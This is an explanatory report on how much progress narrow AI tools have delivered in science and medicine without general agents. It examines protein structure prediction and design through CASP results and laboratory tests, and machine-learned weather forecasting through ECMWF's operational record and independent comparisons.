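# How much scientific and medical progress narrow AI tools have delivered without general agents

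## What counts as a narrow tool, and what counts as progress

Narrow AI tools are systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, forecasting next week's weather or picking out suspicious spots on a mammogram. The best known is the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, which earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They shared it with David Baker, who designs new proteins. General-purpose agents, by contrast, plan and act by themselves to accomplish complex tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes more powerful agents of this kind as a core focus of AI developers.

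Anthony Aguirre, who wants to restrict AI to tools, argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, that without general agents "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's promise for science and medicine, though he grants that cures would take longer. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but narrow tools already have a record of about a decade, which we can at least use to see which parts of the forecast have some support.

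### Tools, models and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique, reposted on a discussion forum as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In his account, both first use data to calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the result, along with the alternatives and their likely effects, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

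Commenters on the repost objected that anyone who owns a tool can turn it into an agent by changing the last step, and that speed gives them a reason to. This seems right about the software, so "tool" describes how people have set up a system at least as much as what is inside it.

In this report, a narrow tool is an AI system built for one kind of task, and people decide how to use its output. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task. It is usually a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. People can use it as a tool, by asking a question and judging the answer, or run it as a general agent, which plans the steps of a long task and carries them out by itself.

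*Sapien* (2026), a paper on policing such agents, explains the mechanism. A control program hands the language model the task and a history of what has happened so far. The model replies with the next action, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer, or with a decision that the task is complete. The control program performs the action, adds the result to the history and asks again. (Engineers call the functions an agent can use in this way its "tools", an unrelated sense of the word.)

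Not everyone would accept these definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that "agent" still has no standard meaning. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process. Researchers have used the word both for programs that merely call other software and for programs that pursue an objective over many steps.

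Distinguishing breadth from autonomy clears up much of the confusion about what counts as a narrow tool. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Autonomy, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it, is the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and on generality, their term for breadth. AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, got a 3 for autonomy and a 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to a browser and other software, got a 3 for both. A Waymo self-driving car got a 4 for autonomy, although all it does is drive. The grades are the two researchers' own judgements, and the language models they graded are now old, but the exact numbers don't matter to the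 general pattern that a narrow system can be as autonomous as a broader one, or more so.

| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One kind of task | AlphaFold: returns a protein structure, which a biologist then uses or discards | Waymo car: drives through traffic without a human driver |
| Many kinds of task | ChatGPT-3.5 in a chat window: answers, then waits | Muse, a commercial personal assistant: carries out everyday tasks for its user |

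Narrow tools belong in the top left corner. A self-driving car is narrow but isn't a tool in this sense, because nobody reviews its output before it turns the wheel. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of AI in research, instead uses a single scale that runs from expert tools through research assistants to autonomous partners, which makes a tool look like an early version of an agent. Using two dimensions lets us ask how far tools can go while staying narrow. A tool-only future, in which people build narrow tools but not general agents, would depend on how far that is.

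### Borderline cases

Several of the most impressive systems are borderline cases, and how they are classified changes how much progress is credited to narrow tools. A system counts as narrow here if people define the problem and the procedure in advance and decide what to do with the output, regardless of what software the system contains.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a search program of the same name. The program uses a general-purpose language model to propose computer code and an automatic checker to score it without human judgement, and the scores guide an evolutionary search for better versions. Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent, as does *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Under the rule above it is a narrow tool, because people pose the problem and supply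 the checker, and the search repeats one fixed procedure. This classification is generous, because although a ban on general agents would still allow AlphaEvolve, its ideas come from a general-purpose model, and a ban on those models would rule it out.

Some drugs, such as the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, came partly from physics simulation, which uses known laws to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. This software qualifies as a narrow tool because it does one job and chemists decide what to make of the results. It is less clearly AI, since the physics part does not learn from examples. Such drugs count here, but AI deserves only part of the credit.

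Whether AlphaFold counts as narrow is open to dispute. Its third version handles DNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and Bengio and colleagues list it as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), likewise included systems that do many distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology. That definition may well be right for assessing risk. For the question of what people could achieve without general agents, AlphaFold 3 counts as narrow because it takes in a list of molecules, returns a predicted structure, and stops. Readers who prefer the other definition can exclude it from the record.

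### How a model learns from examples

Most of these systems rest on deep learning. Developers start with examples that have known answers, such as the chemical sequences of many thousands of proteins, each paired with its laboratory-measured shape. The model is in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first predicted shapes are nonsense. A training program measures how far each prediction is from the known answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. The developers then freeze the weights and feed in proteins whose shapes are unknown.

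This procedure's requirements partly explain where narrow tools have done well. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), the head of Google DeepMind's science programme, writes that protein folding was suitable because it had a vast space of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and a rich supply of structures from decades of laboratory work. Those structures provided the model's training data. In a field without such an archive, somebody has to build one first.

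Training can also make success harder to measure, because a model with enough weights can memorise its examples, much as a student can memorise last year's exam. A fair test therefore uses only cases left out of training. Bengio and colleagues report that test questions often leak into the training data of language models, and that most developers neither track nor disclose this. They add that test scores tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice, even when no questions have leaked.

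### From prediction to benefit

A correct prediction does not help anyone by itself. Getting from a model's output to better health takes four stages: prediction, confirmation by experiment, use, and benefit to people. A hypothetical drug molecule shows how easily success at one stage can be mistaken for success at the next.

Suppose a company that wants to treat heart failure uses a model to score ten million molecules by how tightly they should bind to a certain protein in heart muscle. The company then announces that AI has discovered a heart drug. At this point the top-scoring molecule exists only as an entry in a file, and chemists may find that they cannot make it.

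They make M, and a test-tube experiment confirms that it binds the protein. The experiment does not show whether blocking the protein helps a failing heart. That depends on human biology, which the model did not cover. After animal studies, a phase 1 trial gives M to 60 volunteers to check whether it is safe. It is, and headlines correctly report that the AI drug has succeeded in a clinical trial, but the trial did not test whether M works. A phase 2 trial then checks for early signs of efficacy in 200 patients, and M lowers a blood marker of heart strain by 30%.

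The blood marker is a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for patient benefit. Researchers use surrogates because they change within weeks, while patient outcomes (survival, illness, quality of life) can take years to measure. But a surrogate can improve without any benefit to patients. In phase 3, which should confirm efficacy, 3,000 patients take either M or a placebo, and the researchers count deaths and hospital stays. The marker might fall again while just as many people die on M as on the placebo. The model would then have found a drug that lowers the marker, as its makers asked, but no patient would be better off. In cancer screening, the number of tumours that a scan-reading program helps to find is also a surrogate, since some of those tumours would never have caused harm.

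If deaths instead fall, M has benefited the patients in the trial, and there is evidence of this before M enters general use. For everyone else, the benefit still depends on regulatory approval, price, and whether doctors prescribe M to people like those in the trial.

Real claims confuse one stage with another in the same way. Kohli writes that GNoME, a Google DeepMind model that predicts which crystals are stable, delivered the equivalent of eight hundred years of scientific progress on the day of its release, but adds that the promising candidates "must also be synthesized and tested", so the figure covers only prediction. Kohli also reports that more than three million scientists have used AlphaFold's database, which is good evidence of use but doesn't show what they achieved with it. In *Introductory Notes*, to a collection of essays on AI and science, Manyika (2026), an enthusiast who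 leads research teams in the area, concedes that the stream of announcements has included overstatement, false claims and simulated breakthroughs that did not match reality.

### Compared with what?

Even a real benefit may owe little to the tool, so a new tool needs to be compared with a baseline, an older or simpler method. In a town where it rains one day in twenty, a program that correctly forecasts rain or no rain on 90% of days does worse than a sign that always reads "dry tomorrow", which would be right on 95%. Researchers often make a new model look better than it is, not always deliberately, by comparing it with an outdated model or a current one that nobody tuned.

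A baseline compares methods on the same task. It is harder to compare the result with what would have happened without the tool, which researchers call the counterfactual. If a rival team using ordinary chemistry would have found a drug as good as M two years later, AI's contribution is two years of earlier treatment. That could still save many lives, but it is much less than "AI found a cure" implies. If the rival team would have found it at the same time, AI contributed almost nothing, however well M works.

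Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the tool, so they have to estimate it. The best way is to assign the tool at random and compare the people who get it with those who don't. Uplift studies take a similar approach, comparing how people perform a task with an AI system and with, say, only a web search. Asking users how much the tool helped is a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, while it slowed the experienced ones down by 19% on complex tasks. Those were general-purpose assistants of an earlier generation, and current ones may well do better, but the study shows that users can misjudge how a tool affects their own work.

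### Kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on narrow tools, and they differ in which stage they reach and in how good a comparison they offer.

- In a blind prediction test the organisers hold back the true answers until all entries are in, which guards against memorised answers but leaves open whether anybody needed the prediction.
- Daily verification, the routine of weather forecasting, sets every forecast against what then happened, so lucky hits average out, although a better score does not by itself save a harvest or a life.
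- Computer-checked search can make it nearly certain that an answer is correct, but only where somebody can write the checker, and a correct answer may still be unimportant.
- Laboratory synthesis proves that a predicted material or protein can exist; it may turn out useless or too expensive all the same.
- Clinical trials with random assignment give the cleanest evidence that a treatment helps patients, yet a trial of a drug cannot reveal whether chemists would have found it without AI.
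- Regulatory audits go through the files on approved medical devices and reveal how much evidence stood behind each approval, though a device with thin evidence may work perfectly well.
- Studies of researchers' behaviour follow papers, patents and experiments after a tool's release, and can detect a change in what scientists do, but they struggle to separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed in those years.
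- Theory, here mostly economic models of research, works out how much faster the whole process could go if AI speeds up some steps and not others, and its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions about which steps those are.

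## Blind tests of protein structure prediction and laboratory tests of designed proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it can bind to. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, cheaply from DNA. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AlphaFold2, reports that finding the shape of one protein takes months to years of laboratory work, and that structures were known for around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known sequences. Even for human proteins, decades of experiments had determined the structure of only 17% of the amino acids, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human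 proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). Structure prediction means working out the shape from the sequence alone.

### How the CASP competition works

Since 1994 a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure give the organisers the protein's sequence. The organisers publish it, teams submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory's result. Teams can't have memorised the answers, but a similar protein may already be in the public archive, so the assessors also look at how well methods do without such a template. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions, which the assessors judged against 101 experimental targets, according to the organisers' overview,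 *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

The main accuracy score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as it can, then calculates the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 ångström (Å) of its measured position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the width of a carbon atom. The program does the same for 2, 4 and 8 Å and averages the four percentages. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is about 84. As a rule of thumb, researchers in the field consider a prediction that scores above 90 about as good as an experimental result.

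Papers also report the root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average distance between the predicted and measured positions of atoms that gives large errors extra weight. A lower value means a closer match.

### How AlphaFold2 gets from a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold2 first searches databases of billions of protein sequences for ones related to the target protein, many of them from other species. It then aligns the related sequences in rows so that corresponding positions form columns.

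These columns contain a clue about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 20 and 95 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at position 20, the protein may work badly until another mutation puts a smaller one at position 95. Across many species, the two columns then tend to change together, even though the positions are 75 places apart in the chain. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that the first AlphaFold, which entered CASP in 2018, already used this pattern. But positions can also change together without touching, for instance because both touch a third.

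AlphaFold2 handles this with a network called the Evoformer, which works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, which accumulates evidence about how the two lie relative to each other. The network updates both tables 48 times and passes information between them each time. Much of the updating uses attention, which revises each entry using other entries, with learned weights for how much each one matters.

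The pair table also has to describe a structure that can exist in space. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. This makes consistency easier to learn but doesn't guarantee it.

The next part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and rotate freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts them over several rounds. It lets the chain come apart temporarily so that it can improve one region without moving the rest. AlphaFold2 then feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process, three times in the version that Jumper and colleagues analysed. They found that some proteins reached the right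 shape within the first few updates, while a difficult coronavirus protein kept rearranging almost to the end.

The predicted coordinates come with a confidence score for each amino acid, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. It estimates how closely the predicted distances from that amino acid to its neighbours match the real ones. On 10,795 protein chains that were not in the training data, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.76, so the score is a useful but imperfect warning of errors.

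At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold2's median error for the backbone (the protein chain without its side chains) was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. Jumper and colleagues then tested it on 3,144 newer chains with no close relative in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 Å. The error was somewhat higher partly because they scored whole chains instead of separate segments, but the test largely rules out memorisation as the explanation for the CASP result.

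### AlphaFold3 and the latest CASP rounds

Predictions for single proteins have had little room to improve since then. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and barely in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the experiments, since two careful measurements of the same protein also differ a little. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that at least one entrant got the overall fold right for every target. Most of the remaining errors were in large proteins. Of 21 targets or parts of targets whose best score was under 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

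Proteins rarely work alone, and AlphaFold3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, also accepts DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It keeps the table of pairs but relies less on the aligned sequences, and it replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise. The model starts with a random cloud of atoms and uses the pair table to refine it step by step into a structure. Because the model works on atoms rather than amino acids, it can handle any molecule.

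Two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia, gave CASP16 unpublished data on 228 drug-like molecules bound to four proteins. The organisers ran AlphaFold3 as a control, and it beat every team that entered, as well as an older physics-based program. Its median error was just over 1 Å. Specialists usually count an error under 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for chemists choosing which compound to make next. They suggest a threshold of 1 Å, which about half of AlphaFold3's predictions did not meet.

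These were also easy cases, because all four proteins were well-known drug targets and the public archive already contained structures of them with other molecules attached, including fragments of many of the test compounds. The overview cites a separate benchmark in which accuracy fell sharply for molecules and binding sites unlike the training data. Drug designers also need to know how tightly molecules bind, and those predictions were poor. Their rank correlation was 0.42, which means they put about 71 of every 100 pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing. They didn't improve when the teams were given the true structures.

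Predictions of complexes of several proteins became much more accurate in 2022 and then improved only moderately. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. Complexes of an antibody and the molecule it binds are especially hard to predict, probably because an antibody and a virus protein do not share a long evolutionary history, so their sequences contain no record of matching changes. The group that did best on these combined AlphaFold with a traditional program that tries out ways of fitting two molecules together, but still predicted three of the eight antibody complexes poorly.

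Deep learning has disappointed most on RNA. In 2024 it did no better than older methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was available. Teams usually predicted the standard base pairs correctly, which are the ones that form the double helix, but missed the unusual pairings that help determine an RNA molecule's overall shape. Predicting DNA structures also remained largely unsolved.

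In their plans for the seventeenth round, the CASP (2026) organisers wrote that the 2024 results suggested a plateau, and they chose targets from the weak areas. The results of the new round came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the most promising structure. The rankings only compare teams with one another, so they are not evidence that the plateau has ended.

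Other successors have increased the number of predicted structures. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, which its developers used to build a huge open atlas of predicted structures. The usefulness of such an atlas depends on how far people can trust its individual entries.

### Predictions compared with experimental maps

In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and calculate a map of where its electrons are. They then build a model of the atoms to fit the map and deposit it in the archive. CASP compares predictions with such models, but AlphaFold might be right where it disagrees with them. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023) by comparing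 AlphaFold2's predictions for 102 proteins directly with the maps. They had calculated the maps without using the deposited models, so the comparison was not biased towards those models.

The deposited experimental models fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Part of the gap came from predictions that were right locally but slightly bent or twisted overall. When the researchers corrected for this, the predictions' average correlation rose to 0.67, still well below that of the deposited models.

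They also measured how far each predicted amino acid was from its place in the deposited model. As a baseline, they compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals, which shows how much a structure ordinarily varies.

| AlphaFold2's confidence score | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
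| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Baseline: same protein, different crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Side chains, which often carry out the protein's chemical function, were less reliable than the backbone. Among amino acids predicted with moderate or high confidence, 20% of the side chains pointed in a different direction than in the deposited model, and 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For the pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Errors were just as common among the amino acids that the original publications discussed.

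This result doesn't necessarily contradict CASP's finding that predictions have reached the experimental limit, because the measurements differ. CASP's overall figures use the best prediction for each target from any team, and GDT_TS ignores side chains and gives full marks for anything within 1 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues examined the unaided output of one program, including the side chains. Taking the two together, I think the overall shape of most single proteins is a solved problem, but anyone who needs to know exactly where a drug touches the protein should still do the experiment.

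The predictions also make that confirmation experiment easier and faster. X-ray measurements lose part of the information needed to calculate the map, and crystallographers can recover that information if they start from a model already close to the correct structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as starting models even where every candidate from the archive had failed.

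### Movement, disorder and mutations

Many proteins, or long stretches of them, have no fixed shape. AlphaFold2 still returns coordinates for these regions, often as loose loops with low confidence. In its predictions for all human proteins, only 36% of the amino acids had confidence scores above 90, and 42% had scores below 70. Many of the low scores probably reflect a real lack of a single shape, but they don't show how these regions move or what they do.

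Other proteins switch between several shapes as they work, for instance by opening to let a molecule in. AlphaFold2 was trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive, so it tends to return one shape and miss the rest. CASP16 included ten targets with several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and a team predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one target. Researchers still dispute whether such predictions ever succeed for shapes unlike any in the training data.

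Single mutations are a problem for a different reason. One changed amino acid can stop a protein from folding and cause a disease, but changing one letter in a sequence of 300 barely changes the set of related sequences aligned with it, so the predicted shape usually hardly changes either. In the 2022 round, however, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would cause a protein to swap segments with its partner, an arrangement they had not seen before. In general, though, AlphaFold2 predicts a shape, and a plausible shape is not evidence that the mutated protein is stable.

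### Designing new proteins

Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. Researchers specify what a protein should do, then look for a sequence that does it. Design is also a demanding test, because a newly invented protein has no published structure for a model to memorise.

*De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens et al., 2023) introduced a protein design tool from David Baker's laboratory. The researchers took known structures, scrambled the positions and orientations of the amino acids in up to 200 small steps, and trained a network to recover the originals. To design a protein, they give the network random positions, the structure of a target, and the spots on the target that the new protein should touch. The network predicts a protein structure from these inputs. The software then moves every amino acid slightly towards that prediction,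 adds some random noise, and repeats the process until it produces a clean backbone.

A backbone needs an amino acid sequence before anyone can make the protein, so another network, ProteinMPNN, generates sequences that should fold into it. AlphaFold2 then predicts the shape of each sequence, and the researchers drop designs with low-confidence predictions.

Watson and colleagues tried this on five targets, including the insulin receptor and a surface protein of the influenza virus. They had bacteria produce 95 designs for each target and tested whether the proteins bound their targets. About 19% did, with binding defined as at least half the maximum signal of a molecule already known to bind. This was roughly a hundred times the success rate of the laboratory's earlier, physics-based method. The researchers credit RFdiffusion and the AlphaFold2 filter with about a factor of ten each. A laboratory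 could now find a binder by testing dozens of designs instead of thousands. Electron microscopy showed that the best influenza binder, attached to its target, differed from the design by only 0.63 Å.

The researchers also designed proteins around a short natural fragment that binds MDM2, a protein that drug developers want to block. Of 96 designs, 55 showed some binding, and the best bound about a thousand times more tightly than the fragment alone.

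These experiments take the designs only as far as the confirmation stage. Most of the chosen sites were oily and uncharged, a kind that is relatively easy to bind.

Newer models seem to be considerably better, but success rates are hard to compare. Rosetta Commons' *Next Generation Generative Model Unlocks de novo Designs at Scale* (2026) reports that Proteina-Complexa, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, produced binders for 68% of 127 targets. This figure counts every target with at least one success, from over a million designs in total, about 8,000 per target. RFdiffusion's 19% is the share of individual designs that worked, from 95 per target.

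In October 2026 the Baker laboratory and NVIDIA released a joint successor, RFD4-Proteina. On computational benchmarks, its success rates are five to ten times higher than those of earlier models, according to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026). The announcement also reports that laboratory tests went well but gives no hit rates. One doctoral student there described designing a pesticide-degrading enzyme in a few days that worked many times better than an earlier one that had taken months. This is only an anecdote, but it concerns catalysis, which is harder to achieve than binding.

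### The archive that made this possible

AlphaFold and RFdiffusion were both trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories have deposited structures since 1971. Journals helped it grow by requiring researchers to deposit their structures as a condition of publication. It now holds well over 200,000 structures, many of them repeat studies of the same protein. The bank's American branch has put the average cost of determining a structure at roughly $100,000. At that rate, redoing the whole collection would cost more than $20 billion. AlphaFold2's main training run, by contrast, took about 11 days on 128 processor cores.

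The sequence databases mattered too. When Jumper and colleagues reran the predictions for the CASP14 proteins without two large collections, built partly from genetic material in soil and seawater, the average score fell by 6.1 points. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in general-purpose coding agents, which predict structures reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without it.

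RNA gives some idea of what happens without such an archive. The same research groups have applied the same kinds of network to RNA, with poor results. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of examples is a more likely reason than harder chemistry. In 2024 the bank released only 116 new RNA-only structures.

For drug molecules, a British project called OpenBind aims to produce, within five years, 500,000 experimental structures of proteins with small molecules attached, more than the Protein Data Bank holds today. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect data to grow more slowly for RNA, where each structure is still expensive. They suggest training models partly on their own most confident predictions, as AlphaFold2's developers did with about 350,000 protein sequences. A model trained this way may also learn the errors in those predictions.

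## Weather forecasts checked daily against observations

Weather forecasting has given narrow AI tools their hardest test in everyday use. A weather centre issues new global forecasts several times a day and can measure their errors within days using thermometers, rain gauges and satellites, whereas CASP checks predictions of about a hundred protein structures every two years. The baseline is also strong, because meteorologists have been improving physics-based forecasts since the 1950s.

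The most useful record comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. It runs a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), alongside a learned one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

### How a physics-based forecast works

A forecast starts with measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These measurements leave large gaps, so forecasters combine them with a short-range forecast made a few hours earlier, a step called data assimilation. Suppose the earlier forecast gave a temperature of 14°C for one location, with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 16°C, with a typical error of 1°C. The best combined estimate is 15.6°C, because each source is weighted by the inverse square of its typical error. Assimilation does this for the whole atmosphere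 at once, producing a complete estimate of the weather at one moment, called an analysis.

The model then divides the atmosphere into boxes, which in IFS are about 9 km wide and stacked in 137 layers. It uses the equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate the conditions in each box a few minutes later, and repeats this until the end of the forecast. It uses approximate formulas for individual clouds and other things smaller than a box.

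Small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. For this reason, ECMWF has also run an ensemble since 1992, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the forecast probability of rain is 30%.

### How a learned forecast works

A learned model needs a long, consistent record of past weather. ECMWF produced one, called ERA5, by running a single modern assimilation system over decades of old observations. This kind of reconstruction is called a reanalysis.

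AIFS takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training. AIFS first learned single steps from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. But small errors compound when a model works from its own predictions, so the developers then trained it on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days of forecast. Training took about three days of computing. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

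This procedure does not force the output to obey physics. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more convective rain (rain from rising warm air) than total rain. The developers added a final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total. This improved the rain forecasts considerably, but nothing in the design of AIFS guarantees that it conserves mass or energy.

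### Why early models blurred the weather

Google DeepMind's GraphCast drew wide attention to machine-learned weather forecasts in 2023. Its developers reported that it beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). Like most models of that generation, it was trained to minimise squared error, which tends to make forecasts blurrier at longer lead times.

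Suppose a heatwave has an even chance of reaching a city, giving 40°C, or missing it, giving 30°C. A model that predicts 40°C is either right or off by 10, so its average squared error is 50. A model that predicts 35°C is always off by 5, so its average is 25. Training to minimise squared error therefore pushes the model towards 35°C, a temperature that will not occur. The blurring gets worse at longer lead times because the possible outcomes are further apart, and it understates the peaks that people most need to know about.

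One remedy is to train the model to produce an ensemble and to score all the members together. The usual score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members themselves, so lower scores are better. In the heatwave example, two members that both predict 35°C score 5. If one predicts 30°C and the other 40°C, their average distance from the outcome is still 5, whichever of those temperatures occurs, but half the distance between them is also 5, so they score 0. With this score, the model does better by predicting distinct, realistic outcomes than by averaging them.

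ECMWF trained the ensemble version of AIFS on this score. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, instead uses a diffusion model, as AlphaFold3 does. It generates each ensemble member from different random noise. Its developers reported that it beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations.

### The operational record since 2025

Those comparisons used past weather. AIFS has been making live forecasts as an official ECMWF product since 25 February 2025, and its ensemble followed on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS has been more accurate than the physics model on most variables, with errors typically 5 to 15% lower in the medium range, up to about two weeks ahead. Rain forecasts were about 10% better. This amounts to a gain of half a day to a day in lead time, so an AIFS rain forecast for day six is about as good as a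 physics forecast for day five or slightly later.

*Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that the physics model's forecasts of temperature near the ground have improved by about 1% a year, and that AIFS adds 10 to 15%. At the physics model's usual rate, that gain would take a decade or more. Outside the tropics, the AIFS ensemble also typically made 10 to 20% fewer large temperature errors in winter, and occasionally half as many. It did worse than the physics model in mountainous terrain.

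ECMWF evaluated its own product, but it built both systems and has no obvious reason to favour one. AIFS also beat a recent version of the physics model, which ECMWF had upgraded in November 2024. That upgrade brought the largest improvement in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011.

Both systems received another upgrade on 12 May 2026. AIFS now also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) announced that the single AIFS forecast was better at both than the new version of the physics-based system.

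### A comparison at 9,246 weather stations

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, got a different result when they compared the two ensembles' forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground with readings from 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. The physics ensemble scored about 4% better at every lead time from one to 15 days. Both ensembles scored worse than a baseline that used only the 50 most recent readings at each station.

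Grid size probably explains much of the physics model's lead. Kocsis and Baran compared each station's readings with the forecast for the nearest grid point, and the points are about 9 km apart in the physics model and 30 km apart in AIFS. Wind near the ground depends heavily on hills, coasts and buildings, which a coarse grid smooths away. Weather services usually correct such local errors statistically, as Kocsis and Baran did using the previous 60 days of forecasts and readings. With the better of their two methods, the physics model's lead became small and was statistically significant only for the first four days and day 15. This suggests that AIFS is not much worse at predicting the large weather systems that bring the wind, since a simple local correction would not have made up for that.

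The two results can both be true, because ECMWF's figures cover many variables, while Kocsis and Baran tested wind, the one where local detail matters most. The use of stations can't fully explain the difference, since AIFS's temperature errors were up to 15% lower than the physics ensemble's when Haiden also checked them against stations. Some disagreement about wind remains, because Kocsis and Baran cite an earlier comparison, with other stations and months, in which AIFS predicted wind better in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere.

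### Record-breaking weather

A model trained on past weather might fail in unprecedented weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this with GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then identified every case in 2020 that broke one of these records. Heat alone accounted for 162,751 cases, many of them neighbouring grid points in the same heatwave.

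The learned models were more accurate than ECMWF's physics model on most ordinary days, but the physics model was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

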